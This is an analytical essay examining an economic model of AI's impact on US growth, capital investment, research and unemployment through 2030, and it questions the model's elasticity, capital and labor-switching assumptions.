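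The model also assumes AI can't drive, although self-driving cars are already on the road. Kapoor and colleagues describe them as safer than human drivers and cite the resistance to them as an example of people holding up useful technology. Leaving out such machines is reasonable if they remain uncommon until 2030, and Korinek and colleagues say robotics is the main reason they don't extend the analysis past that year. But the assumption matters a great deal for unemployment, because displaced office workers in the model have to look for work in driving, construction and other physical jobs.

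## Where 15 percent growth comes from

In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 32.4 percent above the no-AI path, for two main reasons. AI makes tasks cheaper, which raises productivity by 13.4 percent. Investment also makes the stock of buildings, machines and computers 56 percent larger, which adds more to GDP than the productivity gain does. The productivity figure is easy to check because it comes from multiplying the scenario's assumptions about AI. The capital figure, which depends on how strongly investment responds to higher returns, is much harder to believe.

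### From cheaper tasks to higher productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that labor and capital don't explain. Korinek and colleagues link cheaper tasks to TFP by starting from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under Hulten's theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, TFP rises by the percentage cost saving multiplied by the activity's share of total spending. If accounting makes up 2 percent of spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. The theorem holds for small savings in an economy that uses its resources efficiently.

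AI performs a fraction m × d of all task instances and lowers the cost of each by a. These fractions count only the tasks that people did before AI, which account for 60 percent of spending, so the formula is:

**Gain in TFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a**

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. In the extreme scenario it is 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or about 14 percent. Each of the three AI numbers is less than twice as large in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one, but because they are multiplied together, the gain is 4.4 times as large. This explains much of the gap between the two scenarios.

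The automation share doesn't appear in the formula, because it has no effect on the cost saving.

The result depends on all three numbers, and the gain per task has the weakest support, because most of the evidence on cost savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI. Acemoglu, who applied Hulten's theorem to AI before Korinek and colleagues did, expects only modest gains partly for this reason, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research. In the extreme scenario, the average gain per task rises even though AI moves into harder work every year.

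The estimated gain also depends on the units used to measure productivity. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experimental study of consultants, analysts and managers working with AI, multiplies a 19.9 percent share of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1 percent and a labor share of 57 percent to get a gain of about 20 percent over ten years. But the formula is meant for cost savings, and no cost can fall by 175 percent. If the figure means that people produce 2.75 times as much per hour, the cost saving in logarithms is about 1.0, and the formula gives a gain of only about 12 percent. Korinek and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the gain in logarithms.

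### Why cheap tasks can't replace expensive ones

The formula's 0.144 is a log change, equivalent to a 15.5 percent increase. The exact solution gives a smaller increase, 13.4 percent, because of how tasks combine, even though it includes a few tenths of a point from faster research.

Suppose AI halves the cost of drawing up building plans. A construction company won't order twice as many, because each building needs only one set, along with concrete, a crane and a crew. The company spends less on plans, so the crew makes up a larger share of its costs. If plans then become cheaper still, the company saves little. Economists call tasks that are needed together in this way complements.

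The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily firms can use more of one task in place of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, so firms use a task only about 5 percent more when it becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others. In the extreme scenario, the task instances that AI performs initially account for 18 percent of all spending. By the paper's equations, their lower cost reduces that share to about 13 percent before any change in wages or the price of capital, so further savings on them reduce total costs by less.

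In this scenario, complementarity lowers the TFP gain by only two or three percentage points, because AI cuts the cost of the tasks it does by only about half. Complementarity would matter far more if AI became extremely cheap. Even if AI did the same 30 percent of task instances for free, TFP would rise by at most 49 percent, because people and ordinary machines would still do everything else at the old cost.

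Jones, one of the paper's five authors, is known for this argument. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, he and the economist Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses their paper as the leading example of economists' caution and cites results such as output only 4 percent higher by 2040. Jones also co-wrote a scenario in which output is 32 percent higher by 2030. The two results are compatible because the scenario assumes very fast automation and describes what would follow. Anyone who believes in weak links can therefore accept the scenario's arithmetic, and their doubts should be about whether AI could perform 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030.

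The evidence for σ = 0.5 is thin. The value comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below one to above one. Korinek and colleagues also apply it within a single task, so in their model a contract review by AI is as poor a substitute for a lawyer's review as it is for a truck journey. A σ of 0.5 seems too low within a task. With a σ of 2 for all tasks, the scenario's TFP gain would be about 22 percent.

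### Capital adds more than productivity

Capital accounts for most of the difference between the 13.4 percent rise in TFP and the 32.4 percent rise in GDP. Economists estimate its contribution by multiplying the growth of the capital stock by capital's share of income. This share rises from 40 to 55 percent in the extreme scenario, and the table below uses the average of the two. The table's figures are approximations based on the paper's results, in log points (a log change multiplied by 100).

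| Contribution to the GDP gap at the start of 2030 | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Higher TFP | 3.1 | 13 |
| More capital | 5.4 | 21 |
| Fewer people in work | −0.5 | −5 |
| Sum | 8.0 | 29 |
| GDP gap in the paper | 8.0 | 28 |

In both scenarios, capital contributes well over one and a half times as much to growth as TFP does. In 2029, the final year, TFP grows by 7.3 percent, less than half of the 15.4 percent growth in GDP.

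The economy needs more capital partly because it is richer. A larger economy uses more warehouses, delivery vans and hospital equipment, as it would after any rise in productivity. Automation adds to the need for capital because capital takes over work that people used to do. When AI replaces a claims handler at an insurance company, the company pays for computing instead of a salary, and the handler can work somewhere else. If the handler retrains as an electrician, the economy has both the claims processed and the wiring done, but someone has to pay for the computers and for the electrician's van and tools.

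So the automation share has a large effect on GDP even though it has none on TFP. If every displaced worker in the extreme scenario found a new job at once, GDP would be a little over 40 percent above the no-AI path, by the paper's equations. If AI assisted workers but automated nothing, GDP would be a little over 20 percent above that path, with the same TFP gain.

### A high growth rate for one year

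The 15.4 percent in the headlines is growth in 2029 alone, while GDP rises 40 percent in total from mid-2026. These two figures imply that GDP grows a little over 7 percent a year until January 2029 and then about twice as fast. Nearly half of the total rise comes in 2029, when AI's share of task instances increases from 17 to 30 percent.

Even 7 percent growth would be extraordinary for the United States, but it is less than half the headline rate. A reader who sees "15 percent growth by 2030" could easily picture several years of growth at 15 percent.

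A new technology can permanently raise GDP without permanently raising its growth rate. When AI halves the cost of reviewing contracts, the economy keeps that saving every year, but the saving adds to growth only once. For growth to stay fast, AI must take on more tasks or do them more cheaply each year. If AI stopped spreading and improving in January 2030, the economy would keep its gains, but growth would fall back towards 2 percent, apart from a temporary boost as unemployed people found jobs.

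The model also limits how much further AI can spread. AI can affect at most 62.4 percent of tasks, and its share stops growing once it performs every instance of them. Korinek and colleagues' projections end at the start of 2030. If their curves for the extreme scenario continued, AI's share of task instances would reach 42 percent in January 2031, 51 percent a year later and 57 percent in January 2033. The yearly increase would shrink from 13 percentage points in 2029 to about 5 in 2032. Growth could stay above 10 percent for two or three years after 2030 if the gain per task kept rising and investors kept building, but then it would have to slow.

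Anthropic says on its page that the economy in the extreme scenario would "double in size every 4.5 years". The word "every" suggests repeated doublings, but the scenario ends before the first one. The paper's wording is more careful because it describes what would happen if the rate were sustained.

Removing the limit would require machines that can also do physical work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, concludes that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. The September model has no such machines. Its growth comes from a large, one-time change in how cognitive work gets done.

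### How much would have to be built

The paper reports the 56 percent rise in capital as one of its results but doesn't convert it into dollars or compare it with actual investment. The arithmetic in this part uses the paper's numbers but isn't from the paper.

Without AI, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of GDP, so a 56 percent increase is worth about two years of GDP (0.56 × 3.5 = 1.96). No-AI GDP at the start of 2030 is about $33.5 trillion at 2025 prices, which makes the additional capital worth about $66 trillion. Nearly all of it has to be added in the three and a half years after mid-2026, at an average of $19 trillion a year.

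That is 56 percent of no-AI GDP each year, on top of ordinary investment. (It matches the 56 percent rise in the capital stock by coincidence, because the capital-output ratio and the number of years are both 3.5.) Because growth is so concentrated in 2029, roughly $30 trillion of the building would fall in that year, when GDP would average about $41 trillion.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. All other private investment is 16.1 percent of GDP. The scenario would therefore need extra investment equal to three times all current American private investment, and more than twenty times current data center spending.

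That buildout is already very large by historical standards and still growing fast. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Together they plan to spend $720 to 740 billion over the full year. These totals are only a rough guide to AI investment. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that they include spending unrelated to AI, and the companies increasingly lease data centers instead of building their own.

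Projected investment also falls short. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of American AI investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, this would be larger than the investment booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications. It is still less than a sixth of the $66 trillion, and it is spread over more than twice as many years.

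Comparing $66 trillion with data centers alone is a little unfair, because the model's single kind of capital includes office towers and trucks as well as chips. The paper's equations imply that about 33 percentage points of the 56 percent rise, worth roughly $39 trillion, are capital that performs automated tasks. The other 23 points, worth about $27 trillion, are ordinary capital for a larger economy.

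Neither amount looks achievable by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI data center campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. At that price, $39 trillion would buy some 950 gigawatts, about five times what he expects the United States to complete by 2032 and nearly twice the country's average power consumption today. Meanwhile, private investment outside AI has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, according to Furman. Over the past year, after adjusting for building costs, factory construction fell 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13 percent.

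The paper also leaves out how all this building would affect demand while it was under way, and several reviewers wanted Anthropic to say so more clearly. Furman estimates that the data center boom has so far raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because about three quarters of the spending goes on imports. At the scale the scenario assumes, the effect would be huge. Nolan worries that mass job losses would cut consumer spending and drag the economy down. Weak consumer spending would matter much less if investors really bought half of everything the country produced, but without that investment the economy would be short of both capital and demand.

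### The authors' defense and the capital supply elasticity

The capital supply elasticity (ε) determines how much capital investors supply in the model. It is the percentage rise in the capital stock for each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital, which is what a firm pays to use a machine or building for a year. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, so the capital stock grows by about 26 percent if the annual return after depreciation rises by one percentage point. In the extreme scenario, the return rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, which is enough for investors to supply the extra $66 trillion.

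The model also has no construction delays. The capital stock adjusts fully each simulated month to that month's return. A data center that would in reality wait two years for a grid connection exists in the model as soon as it would be profitable.

The value of 3 is based on a study by Moll and his co-authors Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, who modeled how much wealth households hold in the long run at different returns. Their figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 6, but the economy in their model takes decades to reach the long run. Korinek and colleagues halved the elasticity because their own horizon is much shorter. They concede that 3 is still "higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply".

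They defend the choice by arguing that AI needs an unusual kind of capital. Most of it is computing equipment, which investors finance in a world market and firms can build in a year or two. Firms can therefore build data centers in the United States without waiting for American households to save more.

This defense is partly right. The United States already imports most of its AI equipment, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes how money from private lenders, infrastructure funds and bond investors now supplements the technology companies' own cash. But the world saves only around $30 trillion a year. An extra $19 trillion a year for the United States would take well over half of that, and other countries would presumably want AI data centers too. The defense also doesn't apply to the $27 trillion of ordinary capital, since warehouses and power lines still take as long to build as before.

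Supply already shows signs of strain at today's much lower level of spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that prices have climbed for direct inputs to data centers such as memory chips. If suppliers could expand easily, a surge in orders would raise output and leave prices roughly unchanged. Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Both facts suggest that supply is tight in the short run, though neither gives a value for ε.

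Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with other elasticities, including an infinite one, where investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return.

| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Capital stock, percent above the no-AI path | 33.5 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 82.2 |
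| Return after depreciation, percent a year | 10.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The GDP gain more than doubles from the lowest elasticity to the highest, even though the AI is the same in every column. The elasticity also determines whether the average wage rises or falls. It matters less in the substantial scenario, where the GDP gain ranges from 6.4 to 10.0 percent.

The table doesn't give growth rates, but if the gain builds up over the years in the same proportions as in the main version, growth in 2029 would be about 11 percent with an elasticity of 1 and about 19 percent with an infinite elasticity. Different assumptions about saving and construction could therefore change the growth estimate by about eight percentage points, even with identical assumptions about AI.

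Even an elasticity of 1 is generous, because it still requires a capital stock one third larger than without AI, or roughly $40 trillion of additional capital by January 2030. With no additional capital, GDP could rise by at most the TFP gain of 13.4 percent, and growth in 2029 would be no higher than about 8 percent. Given what the United States is building, the lower end of this range is much easier to defend than the 15.4 percent in the headlines.

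AI much cheaper than the scenario assumes could also produce a very large GDP gain. In the extreme scenario, a task that AI does alone costs about 45 percent of what a person would have cost, and nearly all of that is payment for capital, which is why the scenario needs so much capital. If such tasks cost only 5 percent as much as a person, TFP alone would rise by about a third, as much as GDP does in the published scenario. An economist who finds $66 trillion of new capital absurd could therefore still expect AI to raise output by a third, but only if they expected AI to be that cheap.

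## Why faster research adds little in the model

Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that does the research needed to build better AI. Yet in the model, faster research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.61 percent by the start of 2030, which accounts for about 0.4 points of the 13.4 percent rise in productivity. Korinek and colleagues call this surprising. It is less surprising given that, in their model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, and research has no effect on AI.

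### The ideas equation

The stock of ideas is what the economy knows about how to produce things, measured by how productive that knowledge makes workers. Its growth follows an equation from Jones's work in the 1990s:

**Growth rate of ideas = constant × research input ÷ (stock of ideas)^2.86**

Doubling research input doubles the growth rate of ideas. But the exponent makes ideas harder to find as the stock grows. When the stock is 1 percent larger, the same research makes it grow almost 3 percent more slowly. To keep ideas growing at the no-AI rate of 1.67 percent a year, research input has to grow 4.8 percent a year, doubling about every 14 years. The exponent is based on a 2020 study by Jones and three co-authors.

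Research input is 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI. AI affects research only by raising GDP, so when it makes GDP 32.4 percent larger, research input is also 32.4 percent larger.

In the model, research also uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of GDP. A dollar of research includes as much trucking and cooking as any other dollar of GDP, so AI helps research no more than it helps the rest of the economy. That is an odd description of work that is largely reading, calculating, coding and writing. Korinek and colleagues argue that physical tasks hold research back, which is true of a cancer trial but much less true of software.

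### Ten percent eventually, 0.6 percent by 2030

A lasting 32.4 percent increase in research input would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10 percent larger than it would be without AI. Ideas would grow faster at first, but the larger stock would make each further idea harder to find, until growth returned to its old rate. The increase in research input is 0.28 in logarithms, so the increase in the stock is 0.28 ÷ 2.86, or 0.28 × 0.35, which is about 10 percent.

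By the paper's equation, an increase of this size takes about 13 years to have half of its eventual effect and about 45 years to have nine tenths. The scenario lasts three and a half years, and for most of that time GDP is only slightly above the no-AI path. More than half of the 0.61 percent comes in 2029.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research input at the start of 2030, percent above the no-AI path | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
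| Growth of the ideas stock in 2029, percent (1.67 without AI) | 1.69 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Ideas stock at the start of 2030, percent above the no-AI path | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Eventual rise in the ideas stock if the extra research continued, percent | 0.6 | 2.8 | 10 |

The first three rows are the paper's results, and the last applies its 0.35 to each scenario.

The 0.61 percent is small partly because the horizon is short, but mostly because AI raises research input in the model by only a third, and only at the very end. If research input doubled in mid-2026 and stayed at twice its no-AI level, the same equation would put the ideas stock about 5 percent above the no-AI path by 2030. If it rose tenfold, the stock would be about 35 percent higher, though that estimate is on the high side because the equation assumes that ten times as many researchers never duplicate each other's work. Someone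 who expects millions of AI researchers by 2028 would reject the model's assumption about research input, but could still accept that ideas get harder to find.

### Self-improvement by assumption

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI is not yet capable of recursive self-improvement but could be sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

The economic model contains no self-improving AI. Korinek and colleagues write that one can think of the gains from self-improvement as "hard-coded" into the gain per task, which they raise by 0.10 a year in the extreme scenario. Better AI could also do more kinds of work, but the share of work affected rises by assumption too. If human researchers made the same improvements without help from AI, every GDP figure in the scenario would be the same. Anthropic's statement that the scenario probably requires self-improving AI is a judgment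 about what could make AI improve that fast, which the model doesn't test.

In the extreme scenario, the assumed rise in the gain per task adds more than ten times as much to productivity as faster research does. If the gain per task had stayed at its mid-2026 value of 0.45, productivity would be about 8 percent above the no-AI path instead of 13.4 percent, by the paper's formula, a difference of about 5 points.

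Research in the model makes every worker more productive but doesn't automate any tasks. If somebody discovered in 2028 how to run AI systems at a tenth of the cost, real firms would use AI for more tasks and save more on each. The gain per task in the model would still be whatever the scenario had already specified for 2029.

At least two of the paper's outside reviewers objected that Anthropic may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. The paper largely accepts this and calls its innovation effects "likely a lower bound".

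Adding the missing feedback could greatly increase the model's productivity gain, even with its other limits in place. If self-improvement brought all cognitive work within AI's reach by 2030 and doubled the gain per task to 1.6, the paper's formula would put productivity about 30 percent above the no-AI path, more than twice the published gain. This assumes adoption stays at the extreme scenario's 60 percent. Growth would still slow once AI had taken over the cognitive work.

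### When research feeds on itself

In other models, growth doesn't slow down. Economists call such growth explosive, though they use the word in more than one way. In growth theory, it can mean that the growth rate itself keeps rising. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, uses it for growth about ten times as fast as today's. The review cites a 2021 study by Tom Davidson, who set the threshold at 30 percent annual growth in world output and tentatively gave a 30 percent chance of reaching it this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The extreme scenario's 15.4 percent growth is about half Davidson's threshold.

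Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use this last meaning in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Korinek is one of the four authors, so he has helped write both a model in which faster research barely matters by 2030 and one in which it can make growth explode. Jones has also worked on both kinds of model. He co-wrote an earlier paper in which AI that automates research can, under certain conditions, produce a singularity, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite by a definite date. Neither economist is contradicting himself, because the September paper leaves out the feedback that drives the results in the other two.

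The ideas equation gives a rough threshold for explosive growth. Suppose a 1 percent larger stock of ideas leads to k percent more research input. Growth in ideas speeds up if k is greater than 2.86, because the additional research more than makes up for ideas being harder to find. If k is smaller, growth settles down again. In the September model, 1 percent more ideas raises GDP by at most about 1 percent, and research rises in proportion to GDP, so k is at most about 1, far below the threshold.

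AI research could be different because its product can also do the research. If AI software became twice as efficient, the same computers could run twice as many AI researchers, who would then work on the next improvement. That again makes k equal to 1, but the exponent of 2.86 is an average for the whole economy, and the exponent for software could be lower. If it were below 1, software research could accelerate by itself, at least until something else, such as chips, ran short.

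Davidson and colleagues extend this reasoning to several kinds of research that help one another. For instance, better software might help engineers design better chips, which could then run more software research. Their model combines this feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so a sector whose own loop is too weak to cause explosive growth can still contribute to it.

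In the simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output reaches a singularity, meaning it becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the sensible reading is that growth keeps accelerating until it meets a limit the simulation leaves out.

The 5 percent requirement is remarkably low, but requiring full automation of software research is very demanding, because no step can still need a person. Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks and find that they don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. It is far from certain that AI will, and this is probably what they and someone who accepts Jones's weak-links argument would disagree about most.

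The result also depends on some automation outside research. Trammell and Korinek concluded in their review that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but "may not produce it in isolation". An AI company could make years of progress in months, but GDP would change little until other firms used the resulting systems and somebody built the computers to run them.

### Is AI already speeding up research?

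The evidence from 2026 varies a lot by field. AI systems proved mathematical results that had been out of reach for decades, so they can do more than the routine parts of research. The September model cannot represent this, because mathematicians in it get only as much additional research input as GDP growth pays for. But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable form. A new theorem also seldom makes anything cheaper within three years.

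In most other sciences, someone has to test whether an idea works. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific AI models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. (Imas also wrote the essay with Moll against double-digit growth.) The surveyed researchers reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. But many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said they needed help checking what AI had produced.

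These answers suggest that the model's research input is too low. In the extreme scenario, it is a little over 1 percent above the no-AI path in mid-2026. If scientists work 45 hours a week and actually save seven, they already get about 18 percent more done in the same time. Self-reported savings are often too high, and an hour saved on writing doesn't produce an hour's worth of discovery if the experiment is the slow part. Still, a true figure as low as 1 percent would be surprising.

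Correcting this would change the 2030 result only slightly. If research input had been 18 percent higher throughout the three and a half years, the ideas stock would be about 1 percent above the no-AI path instead of 0.61 percent. The time savings scientists now report are much too small to cause an explosion, which would require AI to multiply research many times over.

Researchers also use AI more for some tasks than for others. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study co-written by OpenAI staff, analyzed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Of those surveyed, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but scientists who sign up for such a plan are likely to be optimistic about AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji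 warn that faster work on some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain slow.

Laboratory work is one of the slow parts. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a Scientific American report on the Google survey, Hall says AI isn't helping as much there. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) expects AI agents to transform research as they have transformed coding, but even it says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. A lab that tests twenty compounds a month gains little from an AI that proposes two thousand, unless the AI is also better at choosing which twenty to test.

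These bottlenecks make a small effect by 2030 plausible for medicine or materials, even if 0.61 percent is somewhat too low. They apply much less to research on AI itself, where experiments usually run on computers and need no patients or chemicals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and concludes that they are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. But code is the easier part to automate, and in the Epoch tests, leading models still made poor decisions about how to run an experiment and what its results meant. Large experiments also need computing power, which more AI researchers would have to share. If AI overcomes both obstacles before 2030, the assumed rise of 0.10 a year in the gain per task could be far too small.

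## How the model produces mass unemployment

In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent even though the economy produces a third more than it would without AI. This differs from most recessions, in which firms lay people off because they can't sell enough. There is plenty of work for people, but much of it is in construction, driving, cooking and other jobs that AI can't do, while most of the unemployed come from cognitive occupations. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay in those occupations falls too slowly to keep everyone employed, and that moving to other occupations is very hard. Without either of these assumptions, the same AI would cause little additional unemployment.

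### How a software engineer loses a job

In the scenario, AI does about 43 percent of today's cognitive work without a worker by the end of 2029. The economy is also much larger, so employers need more of the cognitive work that people still do, which makes up for part of the loss. By the paper's equations, employers would still want about 27 percent fewer cognitive workers at the pay those workers would have earned without AI.

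An insurer that already has the software it needs won't hire many more engineers just because they have become cheaper. In the model, pay has to fall by about 2 percent for employers to want 1 percent more workers. Employers would keep nearly all cognitive workers in their occupations only if these workers' pay were 42 percent lower than without AI.

Pay doesn't fall that fast in the scenario. The wage rigidity (ξ) is the share of the gap between actual and market-clearing pay that remains after a year. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, so half the gap closes in a year if market-clearing pay doesn't change. In the extreme scenario, market-clearing pay keeps falling, so actual pay stays above it.

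The insurer therefore has more engineers than it wants at the pay it offers. It first stops replacing those who quit. In normal times about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers quit each month, but fewer quit when other jobs are hard to find. During 2029, cognitive employment has to fall by roughly 1 percent a month, so quits aren't enough, and the insurer lays off the rest of the surplus, including the engineer.

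### Looking for another job

The model describes job search using search-and-matching theory, for which Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides won the 2010 Nobel prize in economics. In this theory, employers and job seekers need time to find each other, so vacancies and unemployment exist at the same time. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) builds on the same theory but lets AI systems compete with people for jobs. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, AI takes over tasks but never competes with the engineer for a vacancy.

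An unemployed cognitive worker normally has about a 21 percent chance each month of finding a job, usually another cognitive one. In the extreme scenario, new cognitive jobs become unavailable because the model's cognitive employers post no openings in any month when they lay people off. All cognitive occupations form a single group in the model, so when demand for programmers collapses, schools stop advertising for teachers too. This is one of the model's least realistic features. In reality, hospitals would keep replacing nurses who retire while software companies cut staff, and some laid-off office workers would find other office jobs.

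That leaves the engineer with jobs outside cognitive work, such as becoming an electrician. Two numbers determine how quickly this can happen.

The posting speed is how much of their staff shortage employers in other occupations advertise each month. If they are short of 100,000 workers, they advertise 10,000 additional jobs a month in the modest scenario and 50,000 in the extreme one. The values are assumptions without an empirical source. The extreme scenario's value is the most favorable to displaced workers, because employers advertise openings fastest.

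The switching discount (μ) measures how effective a job search is outside one's own group relative to inside it. If μ is 0.04, then 25 engineers looking for work as electricians count as much as one unemployed electrician.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting speed, share of the shortage per month | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Switching discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Highest possible chance per month of a job outside cognitive work, percent | 13 | 6 | 3 |

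The last row follows from the paper's equations. Even an unlimited number of vacancies couldn't raise the engineer's chances above it.

In the extreme scenario, employers outside cognitive work advertise roughly ten times as many jobs a month in January 2030 as in normal times, and fill fewer than one in five within the month. But an unemployed cognitive worker, such as an engineer, has only about a 2.7 percent chance of getting one of these jobs each month. At that rate, about 70 percent of the unemployed cognitive workers would still be out of work a year later.

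The value of μ matters far more than the posting speed. With everything else as in January 2030, using the modest scenario's posting speed would make the engineer's chance about 2.1 percent a month, while using its μ would make it about 10 percent.

Readers of Anthropic's explorer could easily miss how severe a μ of 0.04 is. It gives a displaced worker a 2.7 percent chance each month of finding a job in a new occupation, which means an average wait of about three years. But readers set μ by choosing how many months a displaced worker needs to find such a job, and in the explorer 0.04 corresponds to about 13 months.

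### Where the values of μ come from

The modest scenario's 0.17 is an estimate for normal times. Korinek and colleagues used 2010 to 2019 records from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. After removing occupation changes that were coding errors, they found that among people who found jobs, 19 percent of those from cognitive occupations moved to the other group, and 11 percent of those from the other group moved into cognitive work.

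These shares depend on how hard it is to switch and on how many jobs each group offers. To isolate the first effect, Korinek and colleagues turned the shares into odds of 19 to 81 and 11 to 89, or 0.23 and 0.12. Plentiful hiring in one group raises one of the odds and lowers the other in proportion, so multiplying the two cancels this effect. The square root of the product is 0.17.

The lower values are assumptions, because AI hasn't yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure how they fare. One reason Korinek and colleagues give for them is that managers and professionals leave cognitive work less often than average. Only 10 percent of those who find a job find it outside cognitive work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. A μ fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09, close to the substantial scenario's 0.08. But this argument works only if AI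 mainly displaces managers and professionals. If AI displaces call center agents and office clerks first, μ should be above 0.17.

Their other reason is that switching is "presumably even harder" when a large part of a group searches at once. The model already includes some of this crowding, because more job seekers per vacancy lower everyone's chances. Lowering μ therefore partly counts the same problem twice. But the model doesn't include crowding in training. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a retraining system with limited places, where each additional displaced worker lengthens the queue for the others. At the peak of the slower of its two transitions, one more displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings.

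Such a queue could easily form. The main federal job-training program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year, and in the extreme scenario more than 10 million cognitive jobs disappear in 2029 alone. Most people who change occupation do so without that program, but the job losses would still be more than 250 times the number of workers it trained. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, suggested the assistance for workers who lost jobs after the NAFTA trade agreement as a model, then admitted that it "didn't work", according to Fortune (2026).

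A μ below 0.17 is therefore reasonable for a very large wave of displaced professionals. But no evidence supports the specific value of 0.04, and the paper doesn't show how much unemployment would change at other values.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Korinek and colleagues tested other values for wage rigidity. The table shows the extreme scenario at the start of 2030, with the same assumptions about AI in every column.

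| Wage rigidity (ξ) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for half the pay gap to close | none | 1 year | 2.4 years | 7 years |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.6 | 17.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.1 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| Cognitive pay, percent relative to the no-AI path | −42.2 | −11.5 | −2.9 | +2.8 |
| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | −1.3 | −21.5 | −25.9 | −28.5 |
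| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 36.6 | 32.4 | 30.5 | 29.2 |

With fully flexible pay, overall unemployment is lower than it would be without AI. The engineer keeps the job but earns about 39 percent less than in 2026. With very rigid pay, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, and engineers who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI.

Cognitive workers as a group may not be better off with flexible pay. Their total pay, counting the unemployed as earning nothing, is about 43 percent lower than without AI when pay is fully flexible, but about 27 percent lower at a pay rigidity of 0.9. Pay cuts save few jobs relative to their size because employers respond weakly to cheaper labor.

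Korinek and colleagues write that there is "no agreed value" for ξ in the literature, and the evidence is mixed. Employers adjust base pay about once a year and rarely cut it in dollar terms, which suggests a value near 0.9. But pay for new hires moves almost one for one with productivity, which suggests a much lower value. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because employers do cut pay when a shock is large and obvious, as many did in 2009 and 2020. Inflation can also lower real pay without a cut in dollar terms. Between 2021 and 2023, prices rose faster than wages, and real pay fell by several percent.

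Pay fell in those episodes, but only by a few percent over two years, which is little evidence that employers would close half of the scenario's 40 percent gap in one year. If employers were as reluctant to cut pay as they usually are, unemployment among cognitive workers would be closer to 24 percent than 18. The only value in the table that avoids mass unemployment is near zero, which is hard to reconcile with how employers treat existing staff.

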